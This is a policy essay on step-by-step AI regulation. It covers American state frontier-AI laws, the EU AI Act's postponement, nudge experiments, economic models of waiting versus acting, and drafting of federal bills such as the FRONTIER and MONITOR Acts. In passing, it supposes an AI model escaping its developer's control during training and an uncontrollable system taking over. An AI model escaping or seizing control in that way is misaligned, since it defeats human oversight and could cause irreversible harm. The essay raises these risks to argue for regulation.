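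SB 53 then became a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois built on the other two laws to create a state-led national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

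The shared wording is good evidence that SB 53 made the Illinois law easier to write. SB 53 probably also made the law easier to pass, because the largest developers already had to follow similar rules in California. We can't tell from the wording whether Illinois would have acted without California's example.

California's SB 53 gave Illinois a law to build on, but it led New York to weaken its own bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after its sponsors agreed to a rewrite based largely on SB 53. The rewrite removed the release ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million.

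Illinois has restored annual audits, one of the duties that California dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the audits will check whether developers comply with the act. Auditors could therefore find that a company followed its own safety framework even if the framework was poor. The audits start in 2028, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

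SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required audits from 2026. Its supporters will now get audits two years later than they had hoped, and only if Congress does not override the state laws. None of the three state laws includes the bill's release ban. This sequence supports a modest version of the claim that one step leads to another. Three states have passed frontier AI laws in ten months, and the latest is stricter than the first, but together they still require less than SB 1047 would have.

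### Europe postpones part of its AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has become weaker in some respects since it passed. Its rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire or who gets a loan, were to apply from August 2, 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and systems built into products such as medical devices or toys have until August 2, 2028, a delay of two years. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the change took effect three days after its publication on July 24, less than a week before the original deadline.

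The official reason for the delay was that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. A company that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it complies with the Act, so without them it must work out what the rules require. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. The legislature had set a date that depended on other organisations' work, which made a postponement likely even if nobody wanted weaker rules.

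But some politicians did want weaker rules. The Council presented the change as part of a campaign to cut red tape and make Europe more competitive. That campaign followed a 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also softens a duty already in force. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. We can't tell how much of the delay came from missing standards and how much from worries about competitiveness, because both were reasons to delay.

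The same law also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It delayed the rules on some uses of AI but not the chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025 and matters most for the companies that build the most capable models. Reports that Europe has paused its AI Act are therefore misleading.

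Critics who think the Act is too strict were not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. The law professor Thibault Schrepel made a similar point before the delay in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, published in The Regulatory Review. He thinks postponing the Act does not make it less rigid, and that it should come up for revision automatically when, for example, reported incidents or small companies' costs pass a set level.

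The European case shows that passing a law does not guarantee that its rules will take effect as written. If the rules start several years later, opponents have time to organise, and companies that have not yet paid to comply have a strong reason to ask for more time. In the formula for judging a step, S should therefore reflect the rules that will probably take effect, which may be weaker than those in the statute.

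### The trouble with famous cases

People who favour step-by-step regulation often cite the Montreal Protocol, and people who oppose it can cite the test ban. These examples are not a random sample, because historians write more about first steps that were followed by something dramatic, and most people never hear of minor rules that led nowhere.

Suppose reformers have won 100 first steps, and a strict regime followed in 20 cases. If books and speeches mention 15 of those 20 successes but only five of the other 80 cases, 15 of the 20 cases they mention are successes. A reader would conclude that steps lead to strict regimes 75% of the time, when the real figure is 20%. The 20% figure alone would not show that steps help. If strict regimes also followed in 25 of 100 similar cases where reformers failed to win the first step, the steps may have made strict regimes less likely. Judging a step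 requires both rates, because the formula depends on the difference between p′ and p.

Climate policy shows that a single success can badly mislead policymakers. When governments agreed a climate convention in 1992, they copied the ozone model of a general agreement followed by protocols requiring specific cuts. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Despite the similar legal design, oil and coal companies had no cheap substitute to sell in 1992.

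A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. For example, researchers could list every environmental treaty from a given period that began without binding cuts, or every major safety bill that a governor signed or vetoed, and then count how often stricter rules followed. They would still have to account for existing support for regulation, which is usually stronger in places that pass a first law.

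### Do mild measures reduce support for strict ones?

Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about the mild measure. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran six such experiments on climate and pensions policy, published in 2019. Their mild climate measure was a *nudge*, a change that steers people without forcing them. It would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strict measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton.

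In the first three experiments, participants imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the carbon tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they didn't have to give up the tax to get the nudge. In the last three experiments, the researchers mainly varied which measure people decided on first. The table shows how many participants supported the tax.

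| Experiment | People compared | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the cost of the tax | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Unrelated nudge, on pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of the questions | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Order, with public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% |
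| Order, before adding information | 379 | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell by 8 to 19 percentage points whenever the nudge was also about energy. Three of the seven falls were small enough that chance could plausibly explain each one, but support fell all seven times, and the combined result is clear. The researchers also found that a nudge to save for a pension reduced support for expanding social security.

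The unrelated nudge had no effect, so people were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge either. Support also fell among the public policy graduates, even though more than half of them had held jobs that influenced policy.

The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope that they could solve the problem without paying for it. In the last experiment, they tried to remove this effect by giving some participants more information. Support for the tax was 72% when people heard that the nudge would make only a small difference to total emissions, compared with 60% without the extra information. It was 73% when they heard that the government could use money from the carbon tax to lower other taxes. Both figures are close to the 70% among people who decided on the tax first. Support for the nudge stayed at around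 80% throughout, even when people heard how little it would do.

These results give campaigners a good reason to say what an audit law leaves undone when they ask people to support it. They are weaker evidence about what happens after a law passes. Participants made hypothetical choices within a few minutes. They never lived under the nudge, saw whether it worked or heard from a campaign group that wanted more. A carbon tax also raises people's own bills, which gives them a strong motive to hope that something cheaper will be enough. A limit on frontier training would affect most voters less directly, so an audit law might take less support away from such a limit.

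Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on AI policy, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could ask some people about a licence for frontier training first and others about an audit law first. They could tell a third group, before it decided on either, that auditors would have no power to stop a dangerous training run. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 70% to 60%, the study would need about 350 people in each group, nearly twice as many as in the last climate experiment. Asking the same people again after a state's audit law had been in force for a year would be even more useful.

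## Decide between acting now and holding out

A legislator who thinks an audit law would do some good may still want to delay voting for it. She might hope to know more about AI in two years, or she might expect an incident that lets Congress pass something far stronger. Waiting to learn more makes sense if new information is coming and a mistaken law would be hard to repeal. Waiting for a crisis makes sense only if the stronger law would do much more good than anything she could get after passing the audit law.

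### What waiting can be worth

The case for waiting to learn uses an idea from finance called a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. For example, a company that owns an oil field can leave the oil in the ground until it sees where prices go, and that freedom is worth money. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a similar option. They can pass a rule now or keep the power to pass it later, and if they act now, they can lose the chance to write a better rule with more information.

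Suppose a licensing law will last ten years. It is equally likely to turn out well, with net benefits of 2 a year, or badly, with net harm of 1.6 a year, and after one year everyone will know which. If nobody can repeal the law, passing it now is worth 2 on average (half of 20, minus half of 16). Waiting a year and passing it only if it looks good is worth 9, because there is an even chance of nine good years. But if Congress could repeal the law after a year without any further loss, passing it now would be worth 9.2, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is better in the first case because the law can't be repealed and Congress will learn how it would turn out whether or not it acts.

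Early rules sometimes target the wrong danger or soon go out of date. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. The $100 million cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would soon have been out of date. Within months of the bill's veto, China's DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

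Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that legislators have more than one chance to regulate AI because they can revise a rule once they know more, but they admit that rules tend to persist in practice. How long they persist depends on the legislature. The European Union amended its AI Act two years after passing it, but in the United States 41 senators can keep a bad law in force, so the case for waiting is stronger there.

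Critics reply that AI is moving too fast for anyone to wait. Rinehart answers that the federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. For existential risks, he argues, "detection is more important than prevention". But this is an argument for a law requiring developers to report on unreleased models, because officials will detect little about them otherwise. Detection also doesn't help with a harm that is already complete when people notice it.

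### Somebody has to build the option

Rinehart assumes that regulators could use their reserve power if they needed it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, deny this. They agree with him that governments regulate new technology badly and that early rules are hard to change, and they think a treaty banning frontier development would be a mistake. But a government can keep its options open only if it has the staff, information and legal authority to act on them. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years. A government that starts once the danger is obvious will probably be too late for a measured response, and may regulate harshly and incompetently.

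They therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and build capacity as fast as possible, through reporting duties, whistleblower protection, model testing, better pay for technical staff and stronger security at AI companies. The burden on companies would be small. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have made about five companies send one email every few months. They would let governments spend almost without limit, because they think even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. This goes too far, since the same money could fund something more likely to help, but it is a fair reply to anyone who opposes a testing office because it might prove unnecessary.

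Winter and Bullock oppose overriding state AI laws before Congress has written its own. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so a ban on state rules would probably last for years with no federal rules to replace them.

Opponents of strict regulation have some reason to resist even these measures, because officials who are able to regulate may do so sooner. Winter and Bullock concede this risk and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because governments can abuse them. A government with the capacity to regulate must also still decide when to act, which a reader of a shorter article by Bullock (2026) called the harder problem.

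Winter and Bullock tell supporters of a treaty ban to back these measures while campaigning for more. Being better than nothing is not enough to justify backing a measure, because it could rule out stronger ones later.

### One package or a series of steps

Governments in Eastern Europe faced a related choice after 1989, when they could free prices, sell state companies and open trade all at once or one reform at a time. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government that has to choose the speed and order of its reforms without knowing whether they will work. Merlevede and Schoors (2005), in *On the speed of economic reform*, set out when each approach is best for a package of two reforms that work poorly apart:

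- If the government knows how the package will turn out, it should enact all of it at once or none of it. Half a package only adds costs.
- If the government is unsure but can undo the reforms at no cost, it should still enact both at once, because trying them costs nothing.
- If the government is unsure, undoing the reforms is costly and there is a real chance that it will want to stop early, it should go step by step.

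Suppose that audits and licensing together have a 60% chance of working, and are worth 100 if they do. If they fail, Congress will want to repeal them. Repealing both would mean a loss of 50, because companies and officials will have organised their work around them, but repealing audits alone would mean a loss of 10. Starting with audits delays the full benefits, which means a further loss of 10. Enacting both at once is then worth 60 − 20 = 40, and starting with audits is worth 60 − 10 − 4 = 46. If repeal caused no loss, the figures would be 60 and 50, and Congress should enact both at once. With the repeal losses assumed here, starting with audits is better if the chance of failure is above 25%.

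The calculation also assumes that a year of audits will show whether licensing would work. If the audits don't show this, Congress will go on to licensing anyway and take the full loss from repealing it if it fails. Starting with audits is then worth only 60 − 10 − 20 = 30.

Merlevede and Schoors estimated how reform affected growth in 25 former communist countries, 12 of which had reversed some of their reforms. In their simulations, gradual reform produced more total output over the transition if the chance of an early reversal was above roughly 22% to 31%, depending on when the reversal came. For gradual reform to produce higher output at the end of the transition, the chance had to be above 41% to 52%. These figures can't be applied directly to AI law, but small steps may make sense there even if a reversal is far from certain.

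Greater uncertainty can also favour one large step over several small ones. In *Uncertainty and Stepwise Investment*, Kort, Murto and Pawlina study a firm that can complete a project in one go, which is cheaper, or in stages, which is more flexible. They find that greater uncertainty makes the single investment more attractive. This result may not apply to legislators, because the firm chooses when to invest, while a legislator has to vote when the leadership schedules a vote.

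Applying these results to AI raises a larger difficulty. A country that botches a price reform can try again, so the main thing that is hard to undo is the reform. Supporters of a pause think nobody can undo the choice to let frontier development continue. If they are right, the argument for small, reversible steps applies to building more capable AI at least as much as to regulating it.

Economists also disagreed about the politics of partial reform. Many who advised the new governments wanted to pass everything while opposition was briefly weak, because they expected a half-finished reform to create groups that profited from it and blocked the rest. Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, thinks this depends on the order of the reforms. If a government starts with those most likely to produce good results, voters may accept less popular ones later to keep what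 they have gained.

Roland adds that it is inconsistent to claim both that reforms are useless without one another and that a partial reform will get stuck. If half a package works badly enough, a government has to complete it or undo it. On this reasoning, reform is more likely to stall after an audit law that works tolerably by itself than after one that keeps revealing dangers no official has the power to stop. Those revelations would put pressure on Congress to add that power, but they would also give opponents an argument for repeal.

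Small steps may not be easier to undo than large ones. In the 1993 version of *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland find that gradual reform can encourage businesses to invest, which makes the reforms harder to reverse. A legislator should therefore not accept an audit law on the assumption that she can drop it later.

### Test first, then decide

Whether to wait also depends on where new information comes from. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, contrast two earlier economic models of AI. In one, people learn about the risk of disaster simply as time passes, which is a reason to delay adoption. In the other, they learn by using AI, so adopting it faster can be better if they can withdraw it later. Similarly, Rinehart expects regulators to learn by watching the market, while Winter and Bullock expect them to learn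 little unless they test models and make companies report.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a product to everyone or must try it on a limited number of users. If it requires a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

Suppose a product would bring benefits of 10 a year and is equally likely to be harmless or to cause harm of 30 a year. Releasing it to everyone has an expected loss of 5 a year. Trying it on 1% of users for a year has an expected loss of 0.05. If the trial shows whether the product is harmless, the regulator can allow full release only if it is, for an expected gain of 5 a year.

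Economists would usually recommend a tax on the harm instead. In the model, taxes fail if developers are more optimistic than everyone else and the regulator cannot tell how optimistic they are. Having to pay for harm afterwards won't deter a developer that expects none. A tax set in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, so they would all pretend to be pessimists. The two-stage policy avoids this problem because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes.

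The policy requires that a release can be undone. In the main version of the model, a product does no further harm once its developer withdraws it. If a release is permanent, the results of a trial come too late to prevent harm, and a product that looks harmful on average should not go even to a few users. Releasing an AI model's weights publicly is close to permanent, because nobody can recall every copy. An AI model that escapes its developer's control during training is worse still, since the harm comes before any trial with users could begin. The policy therefore suits products that run on a company's own servers much better than frontier training.

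Some developers already run limited trials. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic itself decided what the results meant, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues' policy would give that decision to a regulator.

### The choice over two periods

Waiting for a crisis calls for a different calculation. The voting example, which scores AI policies from 0 (no federal rules) to 100 (a full pause), can be extended to cover it. In the first period, Congress either takes the step by passing a law at 40 or holds out and stays at 0. A serious incident then occurs with probability p. If it does, Congress passes a law at 90 if it held out, but only at 80 if it took the step, because the pivotal legislator has less to lose by refusing a stronger law. Without an incident, policy ends up at 40 either way.

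If the benefit of a law is proportional to its strictness, the two choices are worth

step: 40 + 80p + 40(1 − p)

holding out: 0 + 90p + 40(1 − p).

Holding out loses 40 in the first period and gains 10p in the second. Even if an incident is certain (p = 1), the gain is only 10, so taking the step is better.

Now suppose that only the strict regime prevents most of the harm, so that a law at 40 has a benefit of 4, a law at 80 has a benefit of 8 and a law at 90 has a benefit of 100. The values become

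step: 4 + 8p + 4(1 − p)

holding out: 0 + 100p + 4(1 − p).

Holding out now gains 92p and loses 4, so it is better if p is above 4/92, or about 4.3%. In general, with B(x) for the benefit of a law at x, Congress should hold out if

p > B(40)/(B(90) − B(80)).

| Where most of the benefit comes from | Benefit at 40 | Benefit at 80 | Benefit at 90 | Hold out if the chance of an incident is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
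| The first few rules | 60 | 90 | 92 | Never |
| Every rule equally | 40 | 80 | 90 | Never |
| The rules between 40 and 80 | 4 | 95 | 100 | 80% |
| The rules between 80 and 90 | 4 | 8 | 100 | 4.3% |

People deciding whether to back a weak bill should argue about what a law at 80 would fail to prevent, though they often accuse each other of being purists or of selling out instead. Two campaigners who dislike compromise equally will reach opposite conclusions if one has the second row in mind and the other has the fourth. If a law at 80 is a licence and a law at 90 is a verified halt, someone who holds out has to believe that licensing would prevent very little of the harm. Believing that audits would prevent very little isn't enough, as the third row shows.

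Both views have good reasons behind them. Many harms from AI, such as fraud and most cyberattacks, happen many times, and each extra rule can prevent some of them. A takeover by an uncontrollable system might need to happen only once, so a regime that lets even one developer go ahead could leave most of that danger in place. If the chance of an incident is 25%, holding out is worth 19 more than the step on the fourth row's figures and 37.5 less on the second row's. A legislator who is unsure which row is right should therefore hold out only if she is at least two-thirds confident in the fourth.

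These figures give both periods equal weight. If the wait lasts one year and the later law lasts ten, the gain from holding out is ten times as large, and even someone who thinks benefits are proportional should hold out if p is above 40%. But supporters would also have many chances over those ten years to raise a law from 80 to 90, so the whole gap is unlikely to last that long. And p is smaller than the chance of an incident, because Congress also needs a committee chair who wants the strict regime.

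A legislator can often avoid the choice by taking a smaller step, such as a reporting law at 10, which is too weak to stop the law at 90 from passing after an incident. If there is no incident, Congress can still move to 40. The small step therefore leads to the same later laws as holding out, and brings some benefit in the meantime. Suppose a law at 10 has a benefit of 1. Someone who believes the fourth row should then always prefer it to holding out, and should prefer it to the law at 40 if p is above 3.3%. This supports Winter and Bullock's advice to campaigners, as long as nobody persuades the pivotal legislator that a reporting law has solved the problem.

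### Harm during the wait

The incident that campaigners are waiting for may hurt people, and an audit law might have prevented it. Suppose holding out raises the chance of an incident by five percentage points, and an incident does harm worth 200. That adds 10 to the expected harm from holding out. The break-even chance of an incident then rises from 4.3% to about 15% on the fourth row's figures. If the harm were worth 2,000, holding out would never be better than acting now.

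The first serious incident may also be the catastrophe itself, in which case Congress never gets a second vote. If the chance of this is 50% regardless of what Congress does now, the expected gain from the stricter law later is halved, and the break-even chance rises to 8.7%. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years therefore has another reason to accept the law that can pass now.

If living under the audit law changed the pivotal legislator's mind enough, the law at 90 would pass after the step as well, and holding out would gain nothing. The step would then be better in every row of the table, by its first-period benefit.

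### Can political will be saved up?

Supporters of a pause disagree about whether willingness to pause is a limited stock or grows with use. Those who see it as limited want to save it for when a pause would do the most good. For many of them, that is when AI can help with safety research, because a pause might then achieve perhaps ten times as much. They think halting development shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing, and they fear that a pause that produced no results would discredit the next one. This view makes most sense to people who worry that careless developers will catch up during a pause, or that people alive now will miss out on AI's benefits, because both problems get worse with every month of delay.

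The other side argues that there could be more than one pause. The first could leave behind inspectors, monitoring tools and a precedent, all of which would make a second easier to arrange. It could also give researchers time to make the next generation of AI more trustworthy, and so more useful in a later pause. They doubt that waiting for more capable AI will help as much as expected. Developers train models most easily on subjects with plenty of data and feedback that is quick and easy to get, such as coding and mathematics. Philosophy and long-term strategy have neither, and models may learn to produce answers that merely sound convincing. Their opponents reply that these subjects require only thought, not slow laboratory experiments, and that current models already do fairly well at them.

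Part of this dispute is about whether each added year of a pause helps less than the one before. Suppose researchers have an even chance of solving a safety problem without a pause, and every two years of pause halve their chance of failing. The first two years raise their chance of success from 50% to 75%, and the next two raise it only to 87.5%. But if they have to solve four independent problems like this, their chance of solving all of them rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second two years help slightly more than the first. Someone who thinks there is one problem to solve will therefore think a short pause captures most of the benefit, while someone who thinks there are four will want a long one.

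Each side can cite the pause in nuclear testing before 1962, since the record year of tests and the partial test ban both came soon after it. Nobody can tell how much the pause helped or hurt.

The same question arises on a smaller scale for an audit bill, and the answer depends on what the bill would use up. Time for debate is fixed, so if a better bill is nearly ready and the session is about to end, a legislator may have good reason to save the time for that bill. Public alarm after an incident fades whether or not Congress acts on it, so there is little point in trying to save it for later. Passing the bill can either increase or reduce campaigners' energy, since a victory recruits some people and leads others to stop campaigning.

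## Write the step so that it can be strengthened

A legislator who has decided to vote for a step can still affect how hard it will be to tighten later. If the law lets an agency raise its own standards, one official can tighten them, and if it lets states go further, a single state legislature can pass stricter rules. If it allows neither, supporters will need 60 senators again to strengthen it.

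Five texts from the second half of 2026 handle this differently. The first is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. It was a shorter version of their June draft, and LegiScan still listed it as pending in committee in September (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The second is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Politico published it on October 16, and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) set out its terms three days later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican.

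| Text | State laws | Standards and testing | Stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FRONTIER Act (July) | Ceiling on disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules, with no end date | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks; licensed private verifiers assess the largest developers | Commerce Secretary orders it after finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Leaked Anthropic draft (October) | Ceiling on frontier safety laws; states cannot suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Commerce can never set standards; private evaluators certify themselves | Commerce must persuade a federal court |
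| Revised FRONTIER Act (December) | Stronger state laws survive | No binding federal safety standards; independent verifiers | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Stronger state laws survive | Independent verifiers, overseen by a new regulator | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December) | Stronger state laws survive | Government sets standards and tests models inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release |

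### Floors and ceilings

The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new obligations on developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so this ceiling on state law covered most of what those states had done. The June draft's ceiling was broader than the July one but would have ended after three years, while the July ceiling was permanent.

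The bill's wording was also unclear. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposed "new substantive obligations". The Foundation for American Innovation, which welcomed the bill, says it would take precedence over new state laws, while Hashim says it would also override the existing laws of all three states. Courts would have had to decide whether a duty California created in 2025 was still "new" when the state enforced it in 2027. A drafter who wants existing laws to survive should list them by name.

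States would have kept their powers to regulate how people use AI and to protect children. They could probably also have banned the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as California's SB 1047 would have done, provided they did not require developers to get a certificate or an audit first. State attorneys general could have sued developers for breaking the federal disclosure and verification rules, which would have helped if a federal administration chose not to enforce them.

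In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but argued that its ceiling made it worse than nothing as written and wanted Congress to fix it. After the ceiling shrank in July, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that had run advertisements in Trahan's state, gave a more favorable but still conditional verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in a story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a useful test.

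### What a ceiling is worth

Supporters of a ceiling want developers to follow one national rule. The International Center for Law and Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* points out that compliance costs are largely fixed, so they burden small firms most. A company that sells nationwide must also meet the strictest state's rule on every point, and may face a combination of rules that no legislature chose.

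The cost argument depends on which developers the law covers. The original FRONTIER Act put its middle tier of duties on developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year. If all 50 states required their own audits at $2 million each, the total of $100 million would be 30% of the smallest middle-tier developer's yearly spending, a serious burden. It would be 3% for a developer at the top tier's threshold of $10 billion over three years. But only three states have frontier safety laws, and their wording is very similar. Three separate audits would cost the smallest middle-tier developer less than 2% of its yearly spending.

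The center also cites an estimate that the lack of a uniform privacy law costs the American economy $98 billion to $112 billion a year. That is weak evidence about frontier safety laws, since privacy rules affect almost every business with customers. The center's claim that existential risks are a matter for Congress is more persuasive, but it supports passing a federal law and doesn't justify removing state laws before one exists.

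A ceiling can also help win votes. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), most of the bill's six sponsors praise it for focusing on the largest developers or for replacing a patchwork of state rules. One sponsor, Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, calls it "only the first step" but adds that Congress needs a bill that can pass. Three of the six sponsors were Republicans. The December revision dropped the ceiling and has no Republican sponsor, although Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. He may have had other objections, but the change suggests that Republicans value a ceiling. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 but will still need Republican votes to end a filibuster.

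Campaigners can offer a ceiling only once, so they should ask for a lot in return. They could also offer a partial ceiling. For example, a federal law could require states to accept the federal reporting form but let them set stricter safety standards. This would remove much of the duplicated paperwork and leave the states free to act on new dangers.

### The coalition's minimum terms

In September, a group of senators was negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that report, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), sets out what they call the minimum for any federal framework:

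- The government, not the companies, must have the power to set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluations must be compulsory, and examiners should see models before companies deploy them either internally or publicly.
- Federal law must be a floor, leaving states free to add their own rules.

The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They include Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers wrote the draft treaty for a global halt.

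The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to meeting these terms. The revised FRONTIER Act meets the third term but not the first, because it has no binding federal safety standards. Whether the MONITOR Act meets the first depends on who writes the criteria for approval. If a verifier could choose its own criteria, the government would be licensing models without deciding what counts as safe.

The original FRONTIER Act fails on the third term and only partly meets the first. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* reports that one signatory, the consumer group Public Knowledge, supported the bill in July as the best available. The group still asked for more in September.

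### Standards that can move

Congress can write safety standards into a statute or tell an agency to write them. A statutory standard is harder for a hostile president to weaken, and companies can plan for it. But it may soon be out of date, and updating it takes another act of Congress. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, warned against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place" when he endorsed the original FRONTIER Act in a statement posted on Capitol Releases.

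The original FRONTIER Act relied mostly on an agency, so the standard of assessment could have risen without a vote in Congress. A new under secretary of commerce would have had 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would have reviewed them every year. The under secretary would also have licensed private verifiers to assess the largest developers at least every six months. A verifier could have lost its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous.

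One clause, however, would have weakened the bill over time. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the under secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 2 × 10^25, which the law would not cover. The under secretary had to consider advances in algorithms when setting the threshold, which makes little sense if it can only go up. Replacing "increase" with "change" would fix this.

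The bill also fixed the definition of acceptable risk. Developers had to reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweighed it. An under secretary could not have replaced this test with a rule that a 1% chance of catastrophe is too high whatever the benefits.

An agency that can tighten a rule can usually loosen it too. Someone who wants the strict regime would be safer with a statute that sets a minimum and lets the agency only add to it. Developers will object, with some justification, that this allows mistakes to accumulate. Congress could address this by letting the agency withdraw a rule it has added once it publishes evidence that the rule does no good. The Montreal Protocol's tightening clause shows how much the power to tighten rules can achieve in favourable conditions.

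### Who has to prove what

When tests on a model are inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses. Suppose developers finish 20 models in a year, and tests show that 14 are safe and one is dangerous but leave five in doubt. The regulator can hold back only one model if it must prove danger, but six if developers must prove safety.

Under the original FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act before any hearing. If a model seemed to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could issue a provisional order suspending its development, release or internal use. The developer then had ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary had 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the burden was on the secretary to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. A provisional order lapsed after at most 45 days, but a final order could replace it for 90 days, so the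 two could stop a model for about 135 days. The secretary could renew the final order only by making a new finding.

Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a developer had little chance of getting the order lifted during the first 45 days. After that, a court could suspend the final order, or set it aside if it found the order arbitrary or unlawful. The bill also protected developers by making this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop a president from using a vaguer law to punish a company he disliked. It would also remove any other emergency power that might have covered a danger the drafters did not foresee.

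Schiff's MONITOR Act would reverse the burden by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. He introduced the bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) recalls that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and says this failed.

A rule like this depends on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of an earlier proposal that a check before release is binding only to the extent that the agency has the people and tools to keep up. It adds that, with about five frontier companies to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. An understaffed regulator would either delay harmless models or approve applications it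 had barely read. The drafter should therefore specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline, because if a missed deadline counts as approval, a president can in effect abolish the licence by not hiring staff.

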